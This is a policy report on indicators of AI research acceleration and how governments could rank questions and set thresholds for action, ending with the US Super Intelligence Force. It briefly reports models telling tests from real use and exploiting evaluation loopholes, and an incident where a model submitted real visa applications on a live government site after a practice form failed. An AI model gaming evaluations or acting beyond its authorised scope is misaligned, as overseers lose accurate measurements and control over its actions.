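A useful indicator is more likely to appear if one answer to the question is true than if another is. Suppose officials want to know whether a developer is preparing an unusually large training run. Hiring more engineers is weak evidence, because growing companies hire all the time. A contract for a new electricity supply is stronger evidence, although the company might want the power to run models for customers. Officials can test an indicator by estimating how often they would see it under each answer. If they would see it 80% of the time either way, it doesn't help them choose between the answers.

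The indicator also has to appear early enough for officials to act on it. The release of a finished model proves that a training run took place, but by then it is too late to delay the run. Early signs are usually weaker evidence than late ones, so officials often need several early signs to prompt a closer look and a later one to confirm what they found.

An indicator should be hard to fake. A company can easily change a press statement, but it cannot easily hide how much electricity a large data centre uses. Side effects of the work are often good indicators because nobody produced them to impress a regulator. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers now post fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, apparently because AI agents solve more of their problems. If a government began counting those posts, however, a company could move them elsewhere.

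Finally, someone must be able to observe the indicator lawfully and at a bearable cost. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics and assesses how practical and how sensitive each would be. One is the proportion of AI-produced code and analysis found to be defective, compared across different levels of human checking. This would provide a good deal of evidence about whether oversight works, but a company would first have to label everything its AI systems produce and then trace the defects. Headcount and the division of computing power are much easier to report.

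### The first Soviet bomb and the nuclear inspectors

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had been estimating since 1948 that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953. A CIA memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, repeated both dates. By then an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska had collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

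The dust was excellent evidence in most respects. Only a nuclear explosion could have produced that mixture of materials, and the Soviet government could not stop the wind from carrying it. But the dust appeared only after the explosion, so analysts could use it to correct their estimate but not to improve their forecast.

The earlier indicators were harder to interpret. American analysts expected a shortage of uranium ore to slow the Soviet programme, and they underestimated how much ore it could get from mines in eastern Germany and elsewhere. They learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was supplying pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The calcium was evidence of a programme but a poor guide to the date of the first bomb. Spies had also given Soviet scientists details of the American design, so the time the United States had needed was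 a misleading comparison. Officials who estimate how long a foreign developer will take to match an American model could make the same mistake if they ignore copying.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, found a secret enrichment programme in Iraq. It relied partly on electromagnetic separation, a method most experts considered obsolete. The agency responded in the 1990s by compiling the physical model, a description of every known process for turning raw uranium into material for a weapon. The model lists indicators for each process and grades them as strong, medium or weak. A strong indicator almost always accompanies the nuclear activity and rarely appears without it, while a weak one has many innocent explanations. For example, a finished centrifuge is strong evidence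 of enrichment, but high-strength steel is weaker evidence because aircraft makers buy it too.

The agency uses the model in acquisition-path analysis. Analysts list the plausible ways a state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate how long each path would take, then decide what inspectors must be able to detect along it. According to a 2014 IAEA report, analysts do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of the paths. This makes the method easier to apply to friendly states as well as hostile ones, and a government could use it in the same way for its domestic developers.

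For AI, officials could list the ways a developer might speed up: more chips, better methods found by people, better methods found by AI systems, or copying a competitor. They could then check that at least one indicator covers each. The list would be less complete than the IAEA's, because physics limits the number of ways to enrich uranium and nobody knows of a similar limit on ways to improve software.

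### Breaking down one question

Officials may ask whether AI research automation is speeding up any developer's progress enough to shorten the time left for a decision. They cannot measure this until they define "enough", which depends on how long the government needs to act.

Suppose that, at last year's pace, a developer would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, and that the government needs 12 months to pass a law and hire inspectors. If progress becomes twice as fast, the developer would take only 12 months, and the government would have to start at once. If the government needs 18 months, a speed increase of one-third has the same effect. A developer's assurance that its research has not doubled in speed would therefore satisfy a government that needs 12 months but not one that needs 18. These numbers are invented, but officials can do the same calculation with their own estimates.

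Next they set out how the answer could become yes. AI systems take over more research work, so researchers achieve more and the developer's models improve faster. Any of these steps can fail. AI might take over only the easy work, or researchers might design more experiments than the developer has chips to run. Progress might also speed up because the developer bought more chips. In that case the government still has less time, but limiting AI-run research would do little to get it back.

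The table applies this to six indicators. The first five draw on metrics proposed by Chan, Padarath and colleagues.

| Indicator | Reading that would favour "yes" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that AI systems lead | A rapid rise | Comes early, but AI may be doing the work that matters least |
| Staff estimates of how much more they achieve | A large gain on the hardest tasks | People judge their own productivity badly |
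| Share of computing power used by AI systems doing research | A steady shift away from other uses | The company may only have found a wasteful way to use spare chips |
| Spending on computing power as a share of research spending | A rise while chip prices are stable | Higher chip prices would also raise it |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | A faster fall than in earlier years | Staff may have found the improvements without AI |
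| Model scores on tests run by outsiders | A steeper rise across several tests | Comes late, and misses models that the company keeps to itself |

The computing power needed to reach a given test score is probably the most useful of these for measuring pace. If a company needs half as much this year as last year to reach the same score, its methods have become twice as efficient. Officials would then compare that gain with those of previous years. If the company's efficiency doubled every year before it had AI researchers and still doubles every year, its pace has not increased.

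Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect companies' secrets but would not answer this question, which is about *any* developer. If one company in six doubled its pace and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by only a sixth.

### What the evidence showed by late 2026

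The clearest change in 2026 was in how much work AI systems did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out the index behind the company's figure that its Claude models lead 26% of research and development work. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% is the share of work at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, which includes work done jointly under close human direction, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages.

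OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In June, agent time had only just overtaken human time among its research staff. By mid-August, they were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work.

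The effect of this work on researchers' output is much less certain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his assumption about the code is a large one, because AI systems can easily produce long code.

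Another dispute is over how much a given gain in output would speed up overall progress. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this, guessing that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. A fourfold gain would therefore be nearly enough to double progress on Redwood's estimate, but far too little on Anthropic's. Estimates can differ this much partly because researchers need chips as well as time, so working faster does little to speed up progress if most experiments are waiting for computing power.

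Direct measures of pace also conflict. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a capabilities index. The Institute for Progress reports that Epoch's results showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own testing put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. In its September update, Epoch reported that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year it had found in data up to the end of 2025. Epoch can test only models it has access to, so its index could miss a recent change inside a company.

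Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Three months later, METR finished an outside assessment, based on internal data and staff interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat.

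These findings can both be true. Anthropic compared its pace with that of an imaginary company without AI help, whereas METR compared it with the real company's pace a year earlier, when it also had fewer chips. An official might have answered the question "no" after reading only the August statement, or "yes" after reading only the November finding.

For estimating how much time is left, the comparison with a year earlier matters more, and METR is a better source than the company because it had access and has no product to sell. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, though. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what was driving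 the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell how much.

A government that needed 18 of its 24 months to prepare could reasonably treat this as a provisional yes and start. It would have less reason to restrict AI-run research in particular before seeing the redacted evidence, which it could ask to read at the company's offices.

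### How measurements mislead

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust. The model was the same, so the differences came from the measurement.

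The highest of the three values is about 24 times the lowest. The Institute for Progress cites a doubling time of about seven months for time horizons, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at about four months. At those rates, the gap between the lowest and highest values is equivalent to 18 to 32 months of progress. A minister who relied on the lowest value would think she had that much more time than one who relied on the highest.

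Such estimates become unstable when a test runs out of hard tasks. If a model solves nearly every task, the result gives only a lower bound on its capability. For this reason, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now master within months tests that were meant to challenge them for years. Officials should therefore prepare harder tasks before they need them, and run the old and new tests side by side for a while so they can tell whether a jump in the estimate came from the model or from the change of test.

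Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were distinguishing test settings from real use, and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore understate what a model can do.

Companies also define their own figures differently. Google has said that AI generates half of its new code, while Anthropic's figure is over 80%, but the two companies may count different code and different kinds of human editing, so the gap is not a reliable measure of Anthropic's lead. A single company's figures can also become inconsistent over time. Anthropic's index doesn't follow an agreed industry method, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now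 leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If a newer model rates the same task more generously than an older one did, the index rises even though the work hasn't changed. An auditor could check for this by having people and several models rate the same sample of old tasks each quarter.

Staff surveys are cheap, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points to earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from them. The review also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. Officials who relied on the appearance of AL5 work as their indicator might therefore miss most of the acceleration.

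*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests two possible explanations for the gap between Anthropic's capability trend and Epoch's. Anthropic may train more towards the tests it uses internally, which would raise its scores there more than elsewhere. Mythos may also have jumped ahead because it was larger than earlier models, so the jump might not recur. Officials could distinguish between these explanations by giving several generations of models a test that the company has never seen and comparing the results with the computing power used to train each model.

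### How far a reading should change the estimate

Once officials have a reading, they need to decide how much it should change their minds. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose officials start with a 10% probability that a developer's research has sped up enough to matter. They look for an indicator that appears in 80% of cases where this is true and in 20% of cases where it is false. Of 100 such developers, 10 would have sped up, and the indicator would appear at 8 of them. It would also appear at 18 of the other 90. Seeing the indicator therefore raises the probability to 8 out of 26, or about 31%.

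The indicator has tripled the probability, but the answer is still probably "no". People often miss this because they remember the 80% and forget that only 10 of the 100 developers had sped up. Not finding the indicator lowers the probability to under 3%, because it would be missing at 2 of the 10 developers that had sped up and 72 of the other 90.

Suppose a second indicator with the same rates also appears. If it is independent of the first, it appears in 80% of the 8 true cases and 20% of the 18 false ones, which leaves 6.4 true cases and 3.6 false ones. The probability rises to 64%.

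That result is wrong if both indicators come from the same company's data. For example, the company's software records might supply both the share of work that AI leads and the share of code that AI writes. If the records exaggerate AI's role, both figures will be too high, and the second adds almost no evidence. Suppose that, once the first has appeared, the second appears in 95% of cases where the hypothesis is true and 80% of cases where it is false. The probability then rises only from 31% to about 35%.

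Officials rarely know these percentages, but they can still ask what single mistake would make two indicators wrong together. Two newspaper reports of one company announcement count as one piece of evidence. A company's efficiency figures and an outsider's test of its models are closer to independent, because the outsider does not rely on the company's records. Adding a different kind of source usually improves an estimate more than adding another statistic from the same source.

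It is hard to estimate how often an indicator will give a false alarm, because there are still few known cases of developers speeding up or failing to. Officials can apply each indicator to past years, when nobody thinks AI was accelerating research much, and count how often it would have given a false alarm. They should also write down their estimates before they see a new reading, so that nobody can adjust the estimates to fit the result.

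### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

A threshold is the value of an indicator at which officials have agreed to take a particular action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody knows what value of the metrics proposed by Chan, Padarath and colleagues would show that the risk had become excessive. A formula alone cannot settle this, because the right value depends on what the government would do and how damaging its mistakes would be.

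A false alarm leads the government to act when it did not need to, and a miss leaves it idle when it should have acted. If action would prevent the harm, acting makes sense when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a miss. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the government should act above 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much, it should act above 10%. In the invented example, a probability of 31% would justify action in the second case but not in the first. Counting the same company's data twice would raise the estimate to 64% and trigger action in both, so the error could lead a government to restrict a company without good reason.

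Nobody can put a reliable price on a missed intelligence explosion, and an official who makes *M* large enough can justify anything. The sum is most useful for comparing actions. Asking a developer for its underlying data costs little, so a weak sign is enough. Stopping a training run costs a great deal and needs stronger evidence, unless the harm would be irreversible. A government could adopt a series of steps like these, with invented figures:

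1. If one indicator suggests that progress is a third faster than a year ago, officials ask the developer for the data behind it within two weeks.
2. If two indicators from separate sources suggest that it is half as fast again, the government sends in outside evaluators and starts drafting emergency powers.
3. If the evaluators confirm that progress has doubled, the minister decides within ten days whether to seek a limit on AI-run research.

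The last step requires the minister to make a decision but does not specify which one, because nobody can foresee everything that will be relevant. If she chooses not to act, she should have to record why.

Officials also need to consider how often they will test, because more tests produce more false alarms. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors usually keep the probability of a false alarm in a statistical test at 5% or less, because someone has to investigate each one. A government that tested six developers every quarter at that rate would still expect about one false alarm a year. At the 20% rate in the example above, it would expect nearly five, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring two bad readings in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but delay confirmation by three months, which is a long time if the developer really has doubled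 its pace. A quick second measurement by a different method would be better.

Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Some of the best measures of the pace of AI development also come late. These problems are a reason to set low thresholds for starting preparations that a government can cancel, such as drafting a law or training inspectors.

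Agreeing on thresholds early also has a political advantage. The Institute for Progress argues that people disagree about slowing AI research partly because they expect different amounts of acceleration. Someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is impossible loses little by agreeing to act if it happens. If a threshold is crossed, the institute would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work and useful products.

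The action must cover what it is supposed to limit. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, a level defined in the company's safety framework. Over the following week, the chips it allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that fall. This may have been a good result if the danger came from Astra alone, but a government trying to slow research as a whole would have achieved very little with the same restriction.

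A published threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If the rule applied when AI led 50% of research, a developer could have a person approve each step and report the work as a collaboration. Officials can make this harder by using several indicators and keeping some test tasks secret. They should still tell companies what kinds of readings will lead to what kinds of action, so that developers have time to put safeguards in place before their models produce those readings.

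## Ranking the questions, and who does the ranking

Even a government with good questions and indicators will not have enough people to pursue every question. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for 40 technical specialists at $250,000 each, including equipment. If they had to cover 72 questions about six developers, each question would get a little over half of one person's time. Hiring is slow because developers want the same specialists and can pay them more. An agency that moves two testers onto one question therefore takes them off another, even if nobody has decided which question should get less attention.

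### What makes a question worth answering

Officials can rank questions by estimating how much harm a wrong decision would do, how likely the answer is to change the decision, how soon they need the answer, whether they can get it, and what resources that would take.

The first estimate covers only the loss that the answer could prevent, which may be much smaller than the danger. If a minister intends to restrict a model whatever the tests show, more testing prevents no loss, however dangerous the model is.

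Officials can estimate the chance that an answer will change the decision by using the actions they wrote down for each possible answer. Suppose a minister will allow a release unless the model can break into a water company's control systems, and testers think there is a one in ten chance that it can. If the test is reliable, there is a one in ten chance that the result will change her decision.

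Answering a question takes staff and computing power. It also takes the time of the developer's engineers and uses up some of the company's goodwill. Agencies tend to forget these last two because neither appears in their budgets.

A simple formula combines most of these estimates:

value = (chance it changes the decision × chance of getting the answer × loss avoided) ÷ cost

The table uses invented numbers. The loss is in arbitrary units, and the cost is the number of specialist teams needed for a year.

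| Question about | Chance it changes the decision | Chance of getting the answer | Loss avoided | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation at home | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 2 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | 0.25 | 0.7 | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| A foreign developer's computing power | 0.2 | 0.8 | 60 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Composition of training data | 0.02 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 0.36 |

For research automation, the expected saving is 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18 units, or 9 for each of the two teams required. A government with four teams would pursue research automation and the security of weights, and would need eight to add the foreign developer. If it had five, the spare team could almost certainly answer the question about training data. But the answer would hardly ever change a decision, so the team would probably do more good helping with one of the first two questions.

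Small differences in value mean little. If the chance that the research-automation answer changes the decision is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the question's value falls from 9 to 6, below that of the question about the security of weights. Officials should treat those two questions as roughly equal. They can be more confident about ranking both above the training-data question, because the security question is worth about 19 times as much as that one.

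The formula has no separate term for time, so the chance of getting an answer has to mean the chance of getting it before the deadline. Deadlines also affect the order of work. If a training run ends in six weeks, testers may need to examine the security of the weights first, even though research automation scores higher, because they can still test research automation next quarter.

One answer can also affect the value of another. A foreign state that has stolen a model's weights needs relatively few chips to run the model, so an estimate of its computing power would be a poor guide to what the state can do. If officials found that someone had copied the weights, they would have to revisit the question of what foreign states can do.

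### When a good question becomes hard to answer

Suppose the developer stops sharing its internal records, and the chance of answering the question about research automation falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The value of that question drops to 1.5, below the 2.4 for the question about the foreign developer's computing power. An official who followed the ranking would move the staff to the question about computing power.

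But a wrong decision about research automation would do as much harm as before. Before demoting the question, officials should work out what better access would cost. Suppose that for the price of three more teams, the government could place inspectors inside the company and raise the chance of an answer from 0.1 back to 0.6. That would prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15 units. This is 5 units for each extra team, about twice the value per team of the foreign question. Better access would be the better investment if it cost less than 6.25 teams.

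Better access does not always justify the extra teams it requires. If the inspectors raised the chance only to 0.2, they would prevent an expected loss of 3 units, or 1 per extra team, and the government should pursue the foreign question first. Sometimes the government lacks the legal power it needs, which more staff cannot fix, and the official responsible should then take the question to the legislature.

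Demoting every question that a company refuses to answer would also reward refusal. A developer that wanted less scrutiny of its research could get it by withholding the records.

Officials can avoid this by scoring importance separately, as the chance that an answer changes the decision multiplied by the loss avoided. Research automation scores 30 and the foreign developer's computing power scores 12, whatever access the government has. A question that is important but unlikely to be answered belongs in the budget for new inspectors, tests or sources.

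### How priority lists go wrong

Top tiers tend to fill up, as the American ones did, partly because an official who lowers a question may have to defend the choice at an inquiry. One remedy is to give each department 100 points to divide among the questions, so that it can raise one only by lowering others. A department might still put all its points on its own concerns and rely on others to support the shared ones, so the list's owner should treat the points as advice.

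Easy questions also crowd out hard ones, especially when managers judge staff by how many answers they produce. In the worked example, a team that studies training data succeeds 90% of the time and prevents an expected loss of 0.36 units. Each team that studies research automation succeeds only 60% of the time but prevents an expected loss of 9 units. A manager who looked only at success rates would reward the training data team, even though it prevents far less loss.

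Tests of AI agents show how this can happen. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only whether an agent had completed its task, such as booking a flight correctly. They could miss a serious mistake unless they examined every step. The final booking is much easier to check, but a government worried about agents exceeding their authority needs to know what steps they took.

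Specialists tend to defend old topics because their careers depend on them. Someone who has spent ten years studying foreign chip factories may, in good faith, overestimate the loss from ignoring them. He may also be the only person qualified to judge this, so excluding him would not help. Officials could ask for a second estimate from a team that would gain staff if the topic fell in the ranking, then settle the largest disagreements between the two estimates.

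Publicity can move a question up the list quickly. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of changes to AI policy after a relatively unknown Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of the technology. The warning may have been right, but anyone who wants to move a question up after an event like this should say whether the event has changed the estimate of the chance, the loss or the cost. If none of these has changed, the rank should stay the same.

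### Who could own the list

The owner of the list settles disputes about rank, assigns the questions and answers for the results. An intelligence chief is an obvious candidate. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence already ranks foreign subjects through the NIPF and can direct agencies to collect on them. But the law limits what those agencies may do at home, and most of their experience is with foreign threats, so they may be more inclined to ask whether a Chinese developer is catching up than whether an American one is supervising its own research agents. The agencies also have an interest in the outcome. The Washington Post reported that they had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

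A technical body such as CAISI is better placed to estimate whether a test can answer a question and what it would cost, and developers are used to working with it. But its staff have no special knowledge of how much a week's delay would cost a company or how well hospitals could cope with an attack, and they may favour questions that testing can answer. CAISI also lacks the standing to tell the National Security Agency what to collect, and its leadership has been unstable. The Associated Press reports that its director left the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months.

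A regulator can compel answers, and usually has to defend its demands in court. This makes it well suited to handling questions about whether companies are following the rules, but less suited to handling new dangers that no rule covers. The EU AI Office comes closest to this model, but it doesn't control member states' intelligence services. The United States has no general AI regulator.

A cabinet committee includes the people who will make the decisions, and it can order one department to lend staff to another. But its members are busy, as Colby found when he could not arrange a meeting with Kissinger's committee. They also represent departments, so they may agree to include each member's favourite question instead of ranking the questions.

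Each candidate therefore knows some of the numbers in the formula better than others. Cabinet members can say whether an answer would change their decisions and how much harm a mistake would do. Technical staff can estimate how likely a question about domestic developers is to be answered and how much answering it would cost, and intelligence agencies can do the same for foreign ones. The best arrangement is probably a cabinet committee that approves the top of the list, with a small permanent staff to collect and challenge these estimates. One named official should be able to assign people to an urgent question for two weeks without waiting for the committee to meet.

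### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

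Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. It must also review how agencies learn of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and recommend improvements that existing law allows. Officials told the Journal that the force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Its members include the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries, so in practice it is close to a cabinet committee chaired by an intelligence chief.

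The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started the 120 days, so the deadline would be about 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

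They also divided up the other work. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, were to lead a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary agreement with AI companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, leads the risk study.

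The division gives most subjects an owner, but the published accounts do not say how the force will choose between them. If Michael and Kupor both need the same five testers in December, Clayton will presumably have to decide, and no ranking is available to guide him. The risk report's three headings are also broad topics. "Model control" could cover anything from an agent that escapes a test to a faulty customer-service program. It could include AI research automation and the theft of weights, but neither appears by name. The science advisers would help most if they named the decision each risk might affect and estimated how likely better information was to change it.

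The choice of chair could affect the ranking considerably. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". If he put the loss from misjudging a foreign developer's computing power at 200 units instead of 60, that question's value in the worked example would rise from 2.4 to 8, and it would rank above the security of weights. He might be right, but a technical body or a consumer regulator would probably choose a different number. The owner should therefore record the estimates behind a ranking, so that people who disagree with it know which estimate to challenge.

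Incident reporting is the most developed part of the force's work. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, in May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

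The force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned Michael to design a process for this. That process will need to rank incidents. Twenty useless visa applications did little harm, while the break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents attacking another company. If developers report both as "unauthorised action by a model", staff will waste time sorting them. But officials should be careful about ranking only by harm done, because a model that looks for a live government website when its practice site fails might later find a more dangerous one.

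The force has little power to make companies answer. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. On the force, Clayton depends on voluntary cooperation and on other agencies' powers. He had much more authority as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he chaired it from 2017 to 2020 and that the commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

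Having law enforcement officials on the force may make companies less willing to cooperate. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. That gives companies a reason to obey the law, but also to have lawyers review incident reports before sending them.

### What has changed since October

Several agencies have started related work. According to Hoefer, the day after the first meeting, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train advanced models. The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes the task force as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.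 If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI-related investigation or bring charges.

According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department's group will also recommend enforcement priorities. A department needs its own priorities for choosing cases, but if they differ from Clayton's, the FBI could receive conflicting instructions about which AI threats to investigate first, as collectors did when the Pentagon kept a separate list under Colby.

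CISA, which helps companies such as power and water suppliers protect their computers, has had no public role in the AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts worry the task force could struggle to work with those companies without CISA. CISA could tell Kupor's committee how long the companies would take to repair a flaw. Officials need that number to estimate the loss from a late warning.

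CISA is short of staff. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November than in January 2025. The White House said on 25 November that CISA expected to hire more than 400 people in the coming months. It also announced plans to move its own cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The move could make disputes between departments easier to settle, but it could also leave two White House groups with overlapping lists of questions.

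The people in charge have already changed. Cairncross lost his job in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is to succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The force now reports to Stephen Miller, who became chief of staff after it began. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, a few weeks before the risk report is due.

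A list that depends on a few officials may not survive changes like these. The force is planned to last 120 days, only about a month longer than a three-month training run. Its charter allows an extension or a transfer of its work to an agency, so the choice of a permanent owner may come soon.

### The case for Commerce

The Institute for Progress argues that the Commerce Department should lead. The department includes CAISI and administers export controls, so some of the people who need the answers work in the same department as the people who can get them. A civilian department can ask a domestic company about its research without attracting the suspicion that an intelligence agency would. Companies would probably also accept CAISI staff on their premises more readily than intelligence officers.

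But the department's record is mixed. When it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had the testers and the legal powers but apparently no prepared set of questions. Commerce must also promote American exports, which gives it a reason to give a low rank to any question that might lead it to restrict a successful product. And it can't direct the intelligence agencies, whose help it needs to learn about foreign developers.

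Commerce would still be a better owner than Clayton for questions about American developers if Congress gave CAISI more money and stable leadership. Clayton would be better for questions about foreign developers. Two entirely separate lists would create scheduling conflicts, because the same few testers may have to examine an American model and its Chinese competitor in the same week. The National Security Council could settle those conflicts, with both departments submitting estimates in the same form. If CAISI stays as small as it is, putting Commerce in charge would change little, because most of its questions would still have to go to other agencies.

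### Political influence

An owner close to the president might keep unwelcome answers from him, and critics already worry about political interference because CAISI reports informally to the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, separately objected in the Associated Press report that appointing Clayton and Michael presents AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and so draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

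Defenders of the force can point out that Ferguson's committee deals with consumer protection and that the White House has promised to consult civil liberties groups. This partly answers Toh's objection, since both subjects are on the force's list. But listing a subject achieves little unless staff are assigned to it, and the force has not published how it will divide its staff.

Politicians have a legitimate role in ranking the questions. Voters elect them to make choices such as whether protecting hospitals from cyberattack matters more than staying ahead of China. A list written entirely by independent experts could also include many questions that no minister intends to act on. Political influence becomes harmful when an official ranks a question lower because he expects to dislike the answer, or changes the answer after it arrives.

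Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. A person familiar with Cairncross's departure told the Wall Street Journal that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. The Journal also reported that Cairncross had clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of AI models, and either the lack of credentials or these disputes could have been the main reason.

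Written records would make interference easier to detect. Anyone who changes a question's rank could be required to sign a note saying which estimate had changed and why, and the owner could give these notes to congressional committees in confidence. The people who rank the questions also should not edit the answers. These rules wouldn't stop a determined president, and committee members might leak the notes to embarrass him. But officials are likely to choose their reasons more carefully if they know the opposing party will read them.

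### Company influence

Companies have had considerable access to the people making American AI policy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller firms came to Washington on 4 August to review the government's draft framework for testing new models. Sacks, who leads the risk study, made his career investing in technology companies. Democrats in Congress have accused the administration of deferring too much to the industry.

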